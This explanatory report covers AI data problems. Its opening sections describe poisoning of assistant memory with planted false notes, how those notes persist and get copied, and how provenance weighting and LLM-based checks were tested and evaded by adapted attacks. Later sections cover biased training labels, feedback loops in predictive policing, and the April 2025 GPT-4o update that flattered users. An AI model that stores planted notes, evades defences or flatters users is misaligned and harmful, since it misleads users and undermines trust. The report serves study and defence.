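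Genuine notes seem to protect against a false one mainly when the false one fits the question badly. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) used 120 questions whose answers were somewhere in long chat histories, each with about 250 exchanges. For each question, Karunanidhi added three false exchanges, about 1.2% of the total, that reused the question's wording and stated a wrong answer. A false exchange ranked first in the search for every question, and accuracy fell from 85% to 30%. The attacker knew the questions in advance, which is easier to imagine for a common purchase than for a question about someone's private life.

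### Planted memories and planted training data

A planted note usually affects fewer people than planted training data. But it can mislead a whole organisation if its staff share an assistant's memory, and a seller can put the same button in front of thousands of readers. A single note can be enough to change a recommendation, which is far less material than the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

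Poison in a model's parameters lasts as long as people use that model, and may disappear when the developer trains a new one on cleaner data. A planted note is stored outside the parameters, so it can outlive the model and mislead its replacement. It lasts until someone deletes it, the system overwrites it, or newer notes push it out of the search results. In Yang and colleagues' mixed sequences without earlier conversations, the planted instruction's effect weakened over time in four of the five systems. The exception was Letta, which keeps a core set of notes permanently in view, and where the instruction still affected about 15% of tasks more than 30 tasks later.

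A false note is easy to delete, but deleting it does not remove any later notes that repeat it or cancel a contract the user has already signed. If an agent acts on a false note, the record of that session also goes through U, which can produce a new note repeating the falsehood. Yang and colleagues found such copies in 18% to 40% of the cases in which a system retrieved the planted text, depending on the system, and more often after they refined the wording.

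### Recording where a note came from

A filter that looks for malicious commands can miss a false memory written as a plain statement, because the statement contains no command. Karunanidhi's filter caught 83% of the hidden instructions in a standard test but none of the 360 false exchanges, which it could have recognised only if it had the right answers.

A system can instead record where each note came from and give less weight to notes from untrusted sources. Leaving out some smaller terms, the memory system that Karunanidhi tested ranks notes by

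score = w_s × similarity + w_t × trust

Similarity measures how closely a note matches the question. Trust is 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for untrusted material such as web pages. The default weights were w_s = 0.60 for similarity and w_t = 0.15 for trust, so a false note from the web could outrank a genuine one if its similarity was higher by more than 0.15 × 0.7 / 0.60 = 0.175. The similarity of the false exchanges was higher by about 0.32 on average. The defence made no real difference to accuracy under attack, which was 32% with it and 30% without it.

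Changing the weights to 0.45 and 0.35 raised the required advantage to 0.54, and accuracy under attack rose to 47.5%. But the new weights also suppressed true information from untrusted sources. In a test with no attack, where the correct answers came through an untrusted channel, accuracy fell from 86% to 4%. An assistant that used these weights would be almost useless for remembering what its user had learned from the web. Karunanidhi suggests instead limiting the share of retrieved notes that come from untrusted sources, but has not tested this.

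The system also has to keep source labels when it summarises its notes. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) proposes permanently recording each note's origin when the system writes it. The note could then gain authority only if two independent trusted sources confirmed it or the user approved a particular action. Links like those in Microsoft's report would still be a problem because they put the request in the user's own input box, so a simple label might record the user as the source.

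### Approval, expiry and review

Asking the user before storing a note would stop many of these links from working, since few people would approve a note calling an unfamiliar company the best in its field. It would work less well for a plausible claim, such as a colleague's new email address. *Remember, Verify, or Ask?* (2026) also warns that repeated questions burden users, and that checking notes with outside services can expose private queries. It does not measure how many false notes the questions would keep out of a working product.

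Expiry limits how long a false note can do harm, but it removes true notes just as quickly. A limit short enough to stop the Relecloud note would also make the assistant forget its user's real preferences within weeks. Sunil and colleagues tried a gentler version, which gave each note a trust score that declined with age and ignored notes below a threshold. The scores were unreliable, so the experiment did not fairly test expiry. When GPT-4o-mini supplied them, the system rejected all 23 candidate notes, including harmless ones. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it stored 82 notes, 54 of them planted, and gave every one the highest possible score.

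Microsoft advises users to look through their assistant's saved notes and delete any they don't recognise, which Copilot allows. This doesn't make the assistant less useful, but it relies on users suspecting a problem, and Microsoft doubts that most would know how to check.

### What automatic checks cost

Other defences use a language model to check notes when the system saves them, when it retrieves them, or both. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested both checks against false notes that arrived in emails and calendar invitations. Without a defence, agents stored about 98% of the notes, and the attack changed their behaviour about 60% of the time. With the strictest version of both checks, the attack succeeded less than 12% of the time on three of the four models and 20% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B. In one memory system that the researchers examined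 closely, the checks typically took 0.01 to 0.04 off a 0-to-1 score for how well answers matched the correct ones.

The attackers in that study did not know about the defence, which can make a large difference. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, a carefully refined instruction not to save notes from documents cut the rate at which the model Kimi K2.6 saved such notes from 95% to 6.2%, without stopping it from saving notes that users asked for directly. When the attack's wording was adapted to the defence, the rate rose again to 64.6%.

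*The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured the side effects of four defences when there is no attack, as in most conversations. The defences increased the amount of text the model had to process by 0% to 4.5%. One of them, a filter that judged each note on retrieval, withheld at least one note from 14.9% of questions. In an audit of 50 withheld notes, only two had been withheld for good reason. Accuracy did not fall detectably, but the test covered only five conversations and could have missed a loss of a few percentage points. Checking each message's source had no downside in the test, but every message came from the user, so the check never had anything to block.

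## How biased data produces biased outputs

Bias in data can come from the labels, from whose examples the data includes, from the quantity a developer chose to predict, or from associations found throughout ordinary text. Collecting more data fixes some of these problems but not others.

### Past decisions used as labels

In the hiring example, managers had rejected parents returning to work, so the model gave the employment gap a negative weight. Amazon built a tool with a similar problem, according to *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on five anonymous people familiar with the project. The tool gave candidates one to five stars. From 2014, a team created 500 models, each for a particular kind of job and location, and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past résumés. The training data was ten years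 of résumés sent to Amazon, mostly by men.

By 2015 the company had realised that the tool was not rating candidates for technical jobs neutrally. It marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". It gave little weight to common programming skills and favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which appeared more often on male engineers' résumés.

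Dastin attributes the bias to the male majority among applicants, but a majority doesn't always produce a penalty. Suppose 800 men and 200 women applied, all equally qualified, and the firm hired 10% of each group. The word "women's" would then be unrelated to who got the job, so training on the labels "hired" and "rejected" would not push a model to give it a negative weight. If the firm had hired 10% of the men and 5% of the women, the word would predict rejection. A male majority alone is enough only if the model is trained without rejections and scores each new résumé by its resemblance to earlier ones. The Reuters report doesn't specify what Amazon's models were trained to treat as the right answer, so either the male majority or unequal hiring rates could explain the penalty.

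Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral towards the offending terms, but the people who spoke to Reuters said the models could still sort candidates in other discriminatory ways. A model that can't use the word "women's" can still use verbs, colleges or hobbies that are more common among one sex, and training will give these weight if they help to reproduce the old decisions.

Besides being biased, the tool often recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs, and its results were close to random by the time Amazon gave up on it, no later than the start of 2017. It is unclear whether the tool kept anyone from being hired. Amazon said its recruiters never used it to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

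### Samples that leave people out

Data with accurate labels can still be misleading if some groups of people rarely appear in it. Training reduces the average error over all the examples. If a group supplies 4% of them, getting an extra tenth of that group wrong raises the average error by only 0.4 percentage points, so training does little to correct those mistakes. The parameters that matter most for that group are also learned from few examples.

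Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial programs that judged from a photograph whether someone was a man or a woman. They collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and a dermatologist settled where each person's skin belonged on a six-point scale. The programs misclassified these shares of each group:

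| Program | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

The usual tests would have hidden much of this. In IJB-A, a US government collection of faces for testing such programs, 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women and 59.4% were lighter-skinned men. At the error rates in the table, Microsoft's overall error on that mix would have been about 2.2%, roughly a third of what Buolamwini and Gebru measured.

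None of the companies disclosed its training data, so the claim that it included too few darker-skinned women is an inference. Poor photographs could also have caused the errors, so Buolamwini and Gebru checked the results on the South African portraits, which had consistent lighting and poses and showed people with a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's system still made all its errors there on darker-skinned women, misclassifying 23.8% of them.

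The companies' later updates support the inference. All three released new versions, and a retest in August 2018 found that the gap in error rates between the best-served and worst-served groups had shrunk from 20.8 percentage points to 1.5 for Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 for Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM. Microsoft and IBM stressed the importance of training data when they announced their updates, though outsiders could not check what else had changed. The companies may also have tuned their programs to this test, since the original paper contained enough information to rebuild it. Amazon's program, which Buolamwini and Gebru had not tested, misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women in the retest.

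Matching a face to a name is a different task, and recent results there are mixed. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) evaluated the program that British police use to search their national database. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 custody pictures. When the person was not in the database, the program should have returned nobody, but with its similarity threshold at 0.8, it returned at least one candidate in 0.04% of searches for White people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate for Black women was 9.9%, though only 60 took part.

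At a threshold of 0.9, these false matches disappeared for everyone. But the program then missed more people who were in the database, finding 98% of Asian volunteers, 91% of White ones and 87% of Black ones. The custody pictures were balanced by sex and ethnicity, so a lopsided database can't explain the gap in false matches or the gap in missed ones. However, the evaluation did not cover the data used to train the program.

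The program was an old version, and its maker told Biometric Update that later versions are much less biased (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). According to the Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Idemia facial recognition algorithm* (2025), the replacement chosen by the police can be set to work accurately without significant differences in performance between groups.

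### Proxy labels

More data can't repair a label that measures the wrong thing. Suppose a hospital wants to offer extra care to every patient whose need is at least 8 on some scale. It has no record of need, so it trains a model to predict each patient's medical cost and sets the cutoff at a cost of 8. In group A, recorded cost equals need. People in group B receive less treatment when they are equally ill, so their cost is 0.7 times their need:

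group A qualifies at a need of 8

group B qualifies at a need of 8 / 0.7 ≈ 11.4

Group B patients whose need is 10 have a true average cost of 7. If individual costs typically vary by 4 around that average, the model's estimate from 100 patients will typically be off by 4/√100 = 0.4, which puts the cutoff for group B at a need between about 10.8 and 12.1. With 1,000 patients, the typical error shrinks to 4/√1,000 ≈ 0.13, and the cutoff falls between about 11.2 and 11.6. The correct cutoff is 8, but ten times as much data has only brought the estimate closer to 11.4.

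Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found this fault in a widely used commercial product. American health systems used it to choose patients for programmes that offered extra nursing and appointments. The product predicted patients' costs for the next year from insurance claims and did not use race. At the hospital the researchers studied, patients in the top 3% of scores qualified automatically, and doctors considered the others in the top 45%.

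The product predicted cost about equally well for both races. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But at the score for automatic entry, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of conditions. Because all the patients had insurance, Obermeyer and colleagues point to other likely causes, including transport, time off work, distrust of the health system and doctors' own prejudices.

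The study's best-known figure is that removing the bias would raise the share of Black patients among those chosen automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers got this figure by swapping the healthiest White patients above the cutoff for sicker Black patients below it until the patients on either side were equally ill, not by training a model on a better label. The swap used illnesses recorded in the year the product was meant to forecast, so no developer could have known about them in advance.

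In a more practical experiment, they also trained three models on the same kind of data with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was the cost of emergencies and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Switching from total cost to chronic conditions therefore nearly doubled the share, though it remained well short of 46.5%. The chronic conditions model was less useful for forecasting spending, since the patients it ranked highest accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for those the total cost model ranked highest.

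Doctors made the final enrolment decisions but corrected little of the bias in the scores. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the company and the researchers tried a label that combined cost with health, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They kept the same patients, inputs and training process, so the drop is very strong evidence that the original label caused the problem.

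### Associations in ordinary text

Language models pick up social associations in pretraining, as they learn to predict the next word. If writers more often put "he" near "engineer" and "she" near "nurse", a model that reproduces this pattern predicts the text better. This lowers its training loss, which doesn't penalize a pattern for being a stereotype. The effect is the same whether the writers approved of the pattern, complained about it or described the workforce as it was.

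Researchers first measured these associations in word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. One can subtract and add the lists to complete an analogy:

programmer − man + woman ≈ ?

Buolamwini and Gebru cite a 2016 experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which a popular set of word embeddings completed the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to X" with "homemaker". Any program built on those embeddings could inherit the association, even if its developers never gave it any information about sex.

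A modern chatbot also goes through post-training, in which developers can discourage prejudiced answers. This may weaken an association learned in pretraining, hide it in some situations or push the model too far the other way. Researchers therefore can't tell from biased text alone which groups a finished model will favour.

### How language models judge job applicants

Economists test employers for discrimination by sending them pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran this test on 14 language models. For 6,007 real American job postings, they invented pairs of candidates with the same education, work history, age and sex, giving one a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. Each model judged about 24,000 pairs, one candidate at a time, and answered only "yes" or "no" to whether the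 candidate should get a telephone interview.

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, returned a yes to White names 2.12 percentage points more often than to Black names. An earlier experiment with human recruiters at 108 large American companies had found a gap of 1.6 points. None of the 13 models from 2024 or later significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear difference. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured men over women, by 1.92 points. Of the 12 later models tested for differences by sex, ten favoured women, one of them by 5.80 points, and two showed no clear gap.

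These gaps are small. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave both candidates the same answer in 94% of the racial pairs, although a gap of two points can still affect many people if large employers use the same model. The apparent change over time depends on a single model from 2023. Gao and colleagues think changes in post-training caused the shift, which is plausible, but they could not test this because they had no access to the companies' training.

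*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found bias in the more familiar direction. It tested how the wording of a job advertisement affected six models that anyone can download, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Wording that stressed assertiveness and independence lowered the models' scores for women, and stressing cooperation partly reversed the drop. On a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means complete separation, the effect on women was 0.31. Phrases that hint at excluding certain groups had a larger effect on non-White candidates' scores, between 0.65 and 0.76.

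The two studies can be reconciled because they gave the models different information. Gao and colleagues supplied the employer, job title, location and date, but not the text of the advertisement, and the only cue to race was a name. In *Linguistic Triggers*, the models received an explicit label for the candidate's sex or race, and removing the label showed that it was the main cause of the effect. Real applications usually contain a name and no such label, so the larger effects in *Linguistic Triggers* may not carry over to ordinary screening. But real advertisements also contain loaded wording, and Gao and colleagues could not measure its effect because they left out the text.

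### How language models judge patients

The largest reversed effects come from a medical test. Gandhi and Balas (2026), in *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, had a GPT-5 chat model choose between two patients 30,618 times. Each time, only one patient could receive a scarce resource, such as a place on a home monitoring programme or an early specialist appointment. The instructions stated that both patients had the same need, prognosis and expected benefit. The patient descriptions varied in eight ways, including race, occupation and whether the patient was a major donor to the hospital.

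An unbiased model would pick each patient half the time. After adjusting for other differences, Gandhi and Balas estimated that this model would choose an Indigenous patient over a White one 81% of the time and a Black patient over a White one 66% of the time. It would choose a high-status professional over an hourly worker only 30.5% of the time, and it tended to pass over donors and friends of the hospital's leaders. People often treat rich and well-connected patients better, so the model was not simply copying that pattern.

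The design probably exaggerates how much such preferences would matter in practice. The model had to choose a patient although the instructions gave it no medical reason to prefer one, so a slight preference could decide many cases. It picked whichever patient came first 76.6% of the time, which the analysis had to correct for. But tie-breaking may not fully explain the results. The model also gave each patient a priority score out of 100. Equal scores would have been the natural answer, but Black patients scored about 13 points higher than comparable White patients.

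*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises a larger test of recommendations for individual patients. Mahmud Omar and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that differed only in the patient's social description, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. All nine models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. Some LGBTQIA+ groups were recommended a mental health assessment six to seven times as often as other patients. High-income patients were more likely to be recommended advanced scans.

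These results are hard to classify as bias for or against the patients concerned, because an urgent appointment may help them, while an unnecessary invasive procedure or psychiatric assessment may harm them. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, which tested three Chinese models, also found that the bias depended on the task and the model. Qwen, one of the three, recommended more transfers for uninsured patients but less pain medication for women. Testing one model on one task is therefore a poor way to predict how it will behave on another task, or how another model will behave.

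### Why definitions of fairness conflict

Fair treatment is easy to define when two applications differ only in the name, but harder when a system predicts something that occurs more often in one group's records. The best-known dispute about this concerns COMPAS, a tool made by the company Northpointe. American courts have used it to score, from 1 to 10, how likely a defendant is to commit another crime.

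In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the COMPAS risk scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years. Among those who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have been rated high-risk. Among those who did, Black defendants were about half as likely as White defendants to have been rated low-risk. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black people.

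Northpointe replied that a high-risk rating meant the same thing for both races, because about the same share of Black and White defendants with that rating went on to reoffend. This is called predictive parity. Flores and colleagues defended COMPAS using a closely related criterion, calibration, which requires people with the same score to reoffend at the same rate whatever their race. ProPublica had instead asked for equal error rates. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both sides had described the data correctly and that no adjustment to COMPAS could have satisfied both.

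The reason is the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends. In the Broward County data it was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White ones. The table shows an invented score applied to two groups of 1,000 people with these base rates. In both groups, 60% of people rated high risk and 30% of those rated low risk reoffend, so the score is equally well calibrated for each.

| | Base rate 51% | Base rate 39% |
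|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 700 | 300 |
| – of whom reoffend | 420 (60%) | 180 (60%) |
| Rated low risk | 300 | 700 |
| – of whom reoffend | 90 (30%) | 210 (30%) |
| Share of non-reoffenders rated high risk | 280 of 490 (57%) | 120 of 610 (20%) |
| Share of reoffenders rated low risk | 90 of 510 (18%) | 210 of 390 (54%) |

The first group has more reoffenders, so more of its members must be in the high-risk category for the ratings to stay accurate. But 40% of the people in that category never reoffend, so a larger category also contains more people wrongly rated high risk. The gaps here are wider than those ProPublica found, but they arise in the same way.

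Chouldechova expresses the conflict in one equation:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate. PPV is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders rated high risk, and FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders rated low risk. The equation comes from counting the non-reoffenders rated high risk. Out of N people, pN(1 − FNR) are reoffenders rated high risk. For each of them, (1 − PPV)/PPV non-reoffenders are rated high risk. Dividing the total number of non-reoffenders rated high risk by all (1 − p)N non-reoffenders gives the false positive rate.

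If two groups have the same positive predictive value and false negative rate but different base rates of reoffending, their false positive rates must differ, except in extreme cases such as a score that never wrongly rates anyone high risk. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores with many levels. Such a score can't be calibrated for both groups while also giving reoffenders the same average score in each group, and likewise for non-reoffenders, unless the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

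Equalising the error rates makes a high-risk rating more reliable for one group than for the other. Suppose that in both groups the score wrongly rates 30% of non-reoffenders high risk and 30% of reoffenders low risk. With each group's base rate unchanged, a high-risk rating would be right 71% of the time in the first group and 60% of the time in the second. A judge who treated the two ratings alike would be too harsh on the second group or too lenient on the first.

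The choice between these definitions depends partly on what a high score leads to. Chouldechova considers a rule that gives everyone rated high risk a longer sentence. If the extra time were 12 months, non-reoffenders in the first group of the table would serve on average about four and a half months more than non-reoffenders in the second, because 57% of them would get the extra time, compared with 20% in the second group. This is a strong argument for caring about error rates. If a high score instead led to help in finding work or housing, a false positive would do much less harm, and the argument for ratings that mean the same thing in each group would be stronger.

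Both sides also relied on recorded reoffending, which is a proxy label. Obermeyer and colleagues note that measured crime partly reflects how closely the authorities watch different groups. If police are more likely to catch a Black reoffender than a White one, the true base rates are closer together than the recorded 51% and 39%. A score could then match the records equally well for both races and still overstate the risk of Black defendants relative to White ones. Similarly, the hospital product forecast costs accurately for both races but understated how ill its Black patients were.

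## How a system's own decisions bias its next training data

Police records depend partly on where officers patrol. If a program trained on those records also decides where officers patrol next, an area with many recorded crimes gets more patrols, which produce more records. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs affect the data it learns from next. It can make a system very inaccurate even if no one attacks it and every record is true.

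PredPol, a predictive policing program that several American cities have used, is based on a model of earthquake aftershocks, so each recorded incident temporarily raises the predicted crime rate in its area. Officers go to the areas with the highest predictions, and whatever they find becomes new data. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated PredPol on drug crime in Oakland, California. The program kept sending officers back to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions diverged widely from the estimated rates of drug use.

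### Patrols as draws from an urn

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explained this result with an urn model, an old device from probability theory. In the model, a town has one police officer and two areas, A and B. An urn holds one ball for every recorded crime, red for A and black for B. Each morning someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and sends the officer to the area of that colour. If the officer finds a crime there, someone adds another ball of the same colour. Residents report no crimes, and the officer's chance of finding a crime is the area's true crime rate.

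Suppose that rate is 10% in both areas. With r red balls and b black ones, the chance of adding a red ball on a given day is

P(add red) = 0.10 × r / (r + b)

An area's share of new records therefore matches its share of old ones, whatever its share of the crime. The proportion of red balls fluctuates at first, then settles as the urn fills. Its final value is a random draw from a Beta(r, b) distribution, where r and b are the starting numbers of red and black balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely, and the chance that one area ends up with more than 90% of the patrols is one in five. If it starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones, A's long-run share of the patrols will probably be between 55% and 65%. An officer who instead chose areas by tossing a fair coin would eventually find that the crime rates were equal.

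Now suppose the rate is 10% in A and 11% in B. A fair split would give B 52.4% of the patrols, but Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share goes to 100%, because each visit to B is slightly more likely to produce a record, and each record brings more visits.

"Eventually" can be a very long time, though. In this urn, the number of black balls grows roughly as the number of red ones to the power 1.1. If the urn starts with 100 of each, B's share would take about 134,000 days, or nearly 370 years, to reach 60%.

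Dropping old records from the data speeds this up, because the total stops growing and new records keep their influence on the split. In one simulation, Ensign and colleagues gave each ball a 1% chance of vanishing every day and used the two Oakland neighbourhoods with the most recorded drug incidents, 609 and 379. Estimated drug use would have justified sending 56.7% of patrols to the neighbourhood with more incidents, but its share climbed towards 100% over 1,000 simulated days. A third neighbourhood, chosen at random, had only seven recorded incidents, although its estimated drug use was nearly two-thirds of that in the neighbourhood with the most.

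Crimes that residents report are a partial remedy, since they enter the data regardless of where the officer is. Ensign and colleagues emphasise that reports can't remove the loop entirely, but their formula implies that accurate reports remove most of it. If reports and discoveries count equally, B's share in the 10% and 11% example settles at 53.6% instead of 100%, and the busier Oakland neighbourhood's share settles at about 60%.

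### Weighting records by the chance of observation

The correction is to count each discovered crime in inverse proportion to the chance that an officer was there to discover it. If the officer visits A with probability p, the average weight that A adds per day is

p × (true rate) × (1/p) = true rate

and p cancels out. Say both areas have a rate of 10%, and the officer spends 900 of 1,000 days in A. The log will show about 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. Dividing the first number by 0.9 and the second by 0.1 gives 100 for each.

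Ensign and colleagues mainly use a version that discards records instead of weighting them. It drops a crime found in the area that gets 90% of the patrols 90% of the time, and a crime found in the other area 10% of the time, which leaves about nine records from each. This wastes most of the data, but it can filter the input to an existing program without changes to the program. In simulations of PredPol, the uncorrected predictions fluctuated wildly from run to run. With the filter, they stayed around the right ratio but were still noisy.

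Neither version can help if p is zero. An area that officers never visit produces no discoveries to weight.

### What the urn leaves out

The urn model assumes that officers find crime, and residents report it, at the true rate everywhere. Ensign and colleagues call this one of their most crucial assumptions and accept that their correction might fail without it. In simulations of crime in Bogotá that used only victims' reports, Akpinar and colleagues found that models predicted too few hotspots in districts where people reported less, whatever the actual amount of crime. Weighting by patrols would not fix this gap, because it comes from differences in victims' reporting.

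The urn also has no deterrence. If patrols prevented crime, a heavily patrolled area would produce fewer records and the loop would weaken.

The urn model also doesn't compare the program with what police would otherwise do. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore. They found a similar loop in hot spots policing, the older practice of sending officers wherever simple statistics show the most crime. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate over that period, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer one. In some versions it sent too many officers to White neighbourhoods, the opposite of what earlier studies had led people to expect. A loop exaggerates whatever imbalance is in the records, and that imbalance differs between cities.

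The real-world evidence is thin. Semsar and colleagues describe a randomised trial from 2018 that compared days when a predictive program chose the hotspots with days when human analysts did, and found no significant racial difference in arrests. This offers some reassurance about replacing the analysts, but the trial did not measure whether patrols would become more concentrated over years of use. The analysts' choices may also have created a feedback loop.

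### Ratings and the flattering GPT-4o

Chatbot ratings can create a feedback loop even when nobody misuses them. People can rate only the answers a chatbot gives, and the next version gives more answers like the ones they approved of.

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. On Sunday the 27th the company changed the model's standing instructions in response, and on Monday it began a full return to the previous version, which took about a day.

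OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The April update added another, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The weights affect which answers earn the highest reward. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for likely approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval makes up 20% of the reward, the frank answer scores higher overall, by 0.74 to 0.58. If approval makes up half, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.65.

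OpenAI believes that the changes in its GPT‑4o update together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. But the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI called its account an early assessment. It published no experiment that removed only the user ratings, so how much of the flattery they caused remains unknown.

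The failure of the checks is better documented. The automated tests generally gave good results, but none of the tests required for release measured flattery. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI overruled them, largely because the small group of users who had tried the update liked it. The model had been trained partly on approval, and trials of this kind also measure approval, through thumbs-up rates, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.

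### What Meta found in its ratings

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed account of ratings in a working product. It describes how Meta built 15 successive versions of a model for the AI characters people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta aimed to make people chat more, and after the public launch, each cycle drew on conversations with deployed versions.

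The team trained small models to predict how a user would react to an answer, including whether they would give it a thumbs-up. It judged these models unsuitable as a direct training target because the ratings reflected more than the quality of the answer. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where phrases such as "thank you" and "have a good night" are common, so the models gave higher scores to flattery and farewells. Users rarely rated clarifying questions, waiting instead for the final answer, so the models also scored long answers above questions about what the user meant. The proportion of positive ratings varied between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the models could score an answer by the type of conversation it came from.

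Meta still used the thumbs-up predictor, but only as one of several scores for choosing which sample answers to train on. Nie and colleagues describe the underlying study as small and give no figures for the size of each bias. They also judged the ratings against Meta's goal of engagement, so a developer who cared more about honesty might find more faults in the ratings.

Training that pushes too hard on predicted approval of any kind can reduce use, as happened with version 12. A model trained to predict preferences in real users' conversations scored version 12's answers above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. A similar model trained on internal testers' conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. In the live trial, the number of people engaging barely changed, but those who did used it 2.9% less. Meta has since treated any rate above 65% as a warning.

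A feedback loop can also form when a model trains on conversations that its earlier versions took part in. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues hid all emojis from the model that scored the answers, so that it could not reward them. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They concluded that the model was copying the style of earlier turns in the training conversations, many of which an earlier version would have written. Meta still had good reason to keep using recent conversations, because training on the latest version's conversations instead of older ones increased the depth of engagement by 10.6%.

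### Loans that nobody made

A chatbot's training data can include users' ratings of the answers it gave, but not of the answers it didn't give. Similarly, a lender's data don't show whether rejected applicants would have repaid a loan. Researchers use the term "selective labels" when a decision determines whether anyone will learn the outcome. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) traces the term to a 2017 study of bail by Lakkaraju and colleagues. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody finds out what that person would have done if released.

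Suppose a lender rejects any group of applicants whose estimated default rate is above 20%. It has made only ten loans to beekeepers, and three went unpaid, so it estimates a default rate of 30% and stops lending to them. The true rate is 10%, and the three defaults were bad luck. At that rate, about one in 14 groups of ten loans would have three or more defaults. Because the lender makes no more loans to beekeepers, it gets no new evidence about them, and its estimate stays at 30% however often it retrains. If it had instead underestimated the risk, it would have kept lending, and the later defaults would have corrected the estimate.

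The missing part of the data can be very large. *Hidden Tails* (2026) examines the American lender LendingClub, which in 2012 issued 53,367 loans and rejected 337,277 applications. About 46% of all applications had a credit score below 660, and none of them led to a loan. Weighting can't help here, for the same reason it can't help with an area no officer visits.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that retraining only on accepted applicants can produce a model as far from the right one as the allowed range of parameters permits. In their example, every applicant would repay. A single feature x is −1 for nine-tenths of applicants and +1 for the rest. The lender accepts anyone for whom θx is at least zero, where θ may lie between 0 and some maximum. If the lender could train on everyone's repayments, the best value would be θ =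 0, which accepts all applicants. But a lender that starts with any positive θ accepts only people with x = +1. They all repay, and the next round of training raises θ to its maximum. The example is deliberately extreme, but the error arises without any applicant changing their behaviour or lying on a form.

Lenders often try to fill the gap in their data by estimating how rejected applicants would have behaved, a practice called reject inference. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, could test such methods unusually well because they had data on loans that a lender had approved at random. The methods offered only modest gains, and tests that used only previously accepted clients gave misleading results. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that a lender's data may not contain the information needed to correct the bias.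 It reanalyses a German bank's records of 9,780 applications, of which the bank accepted 4,000.

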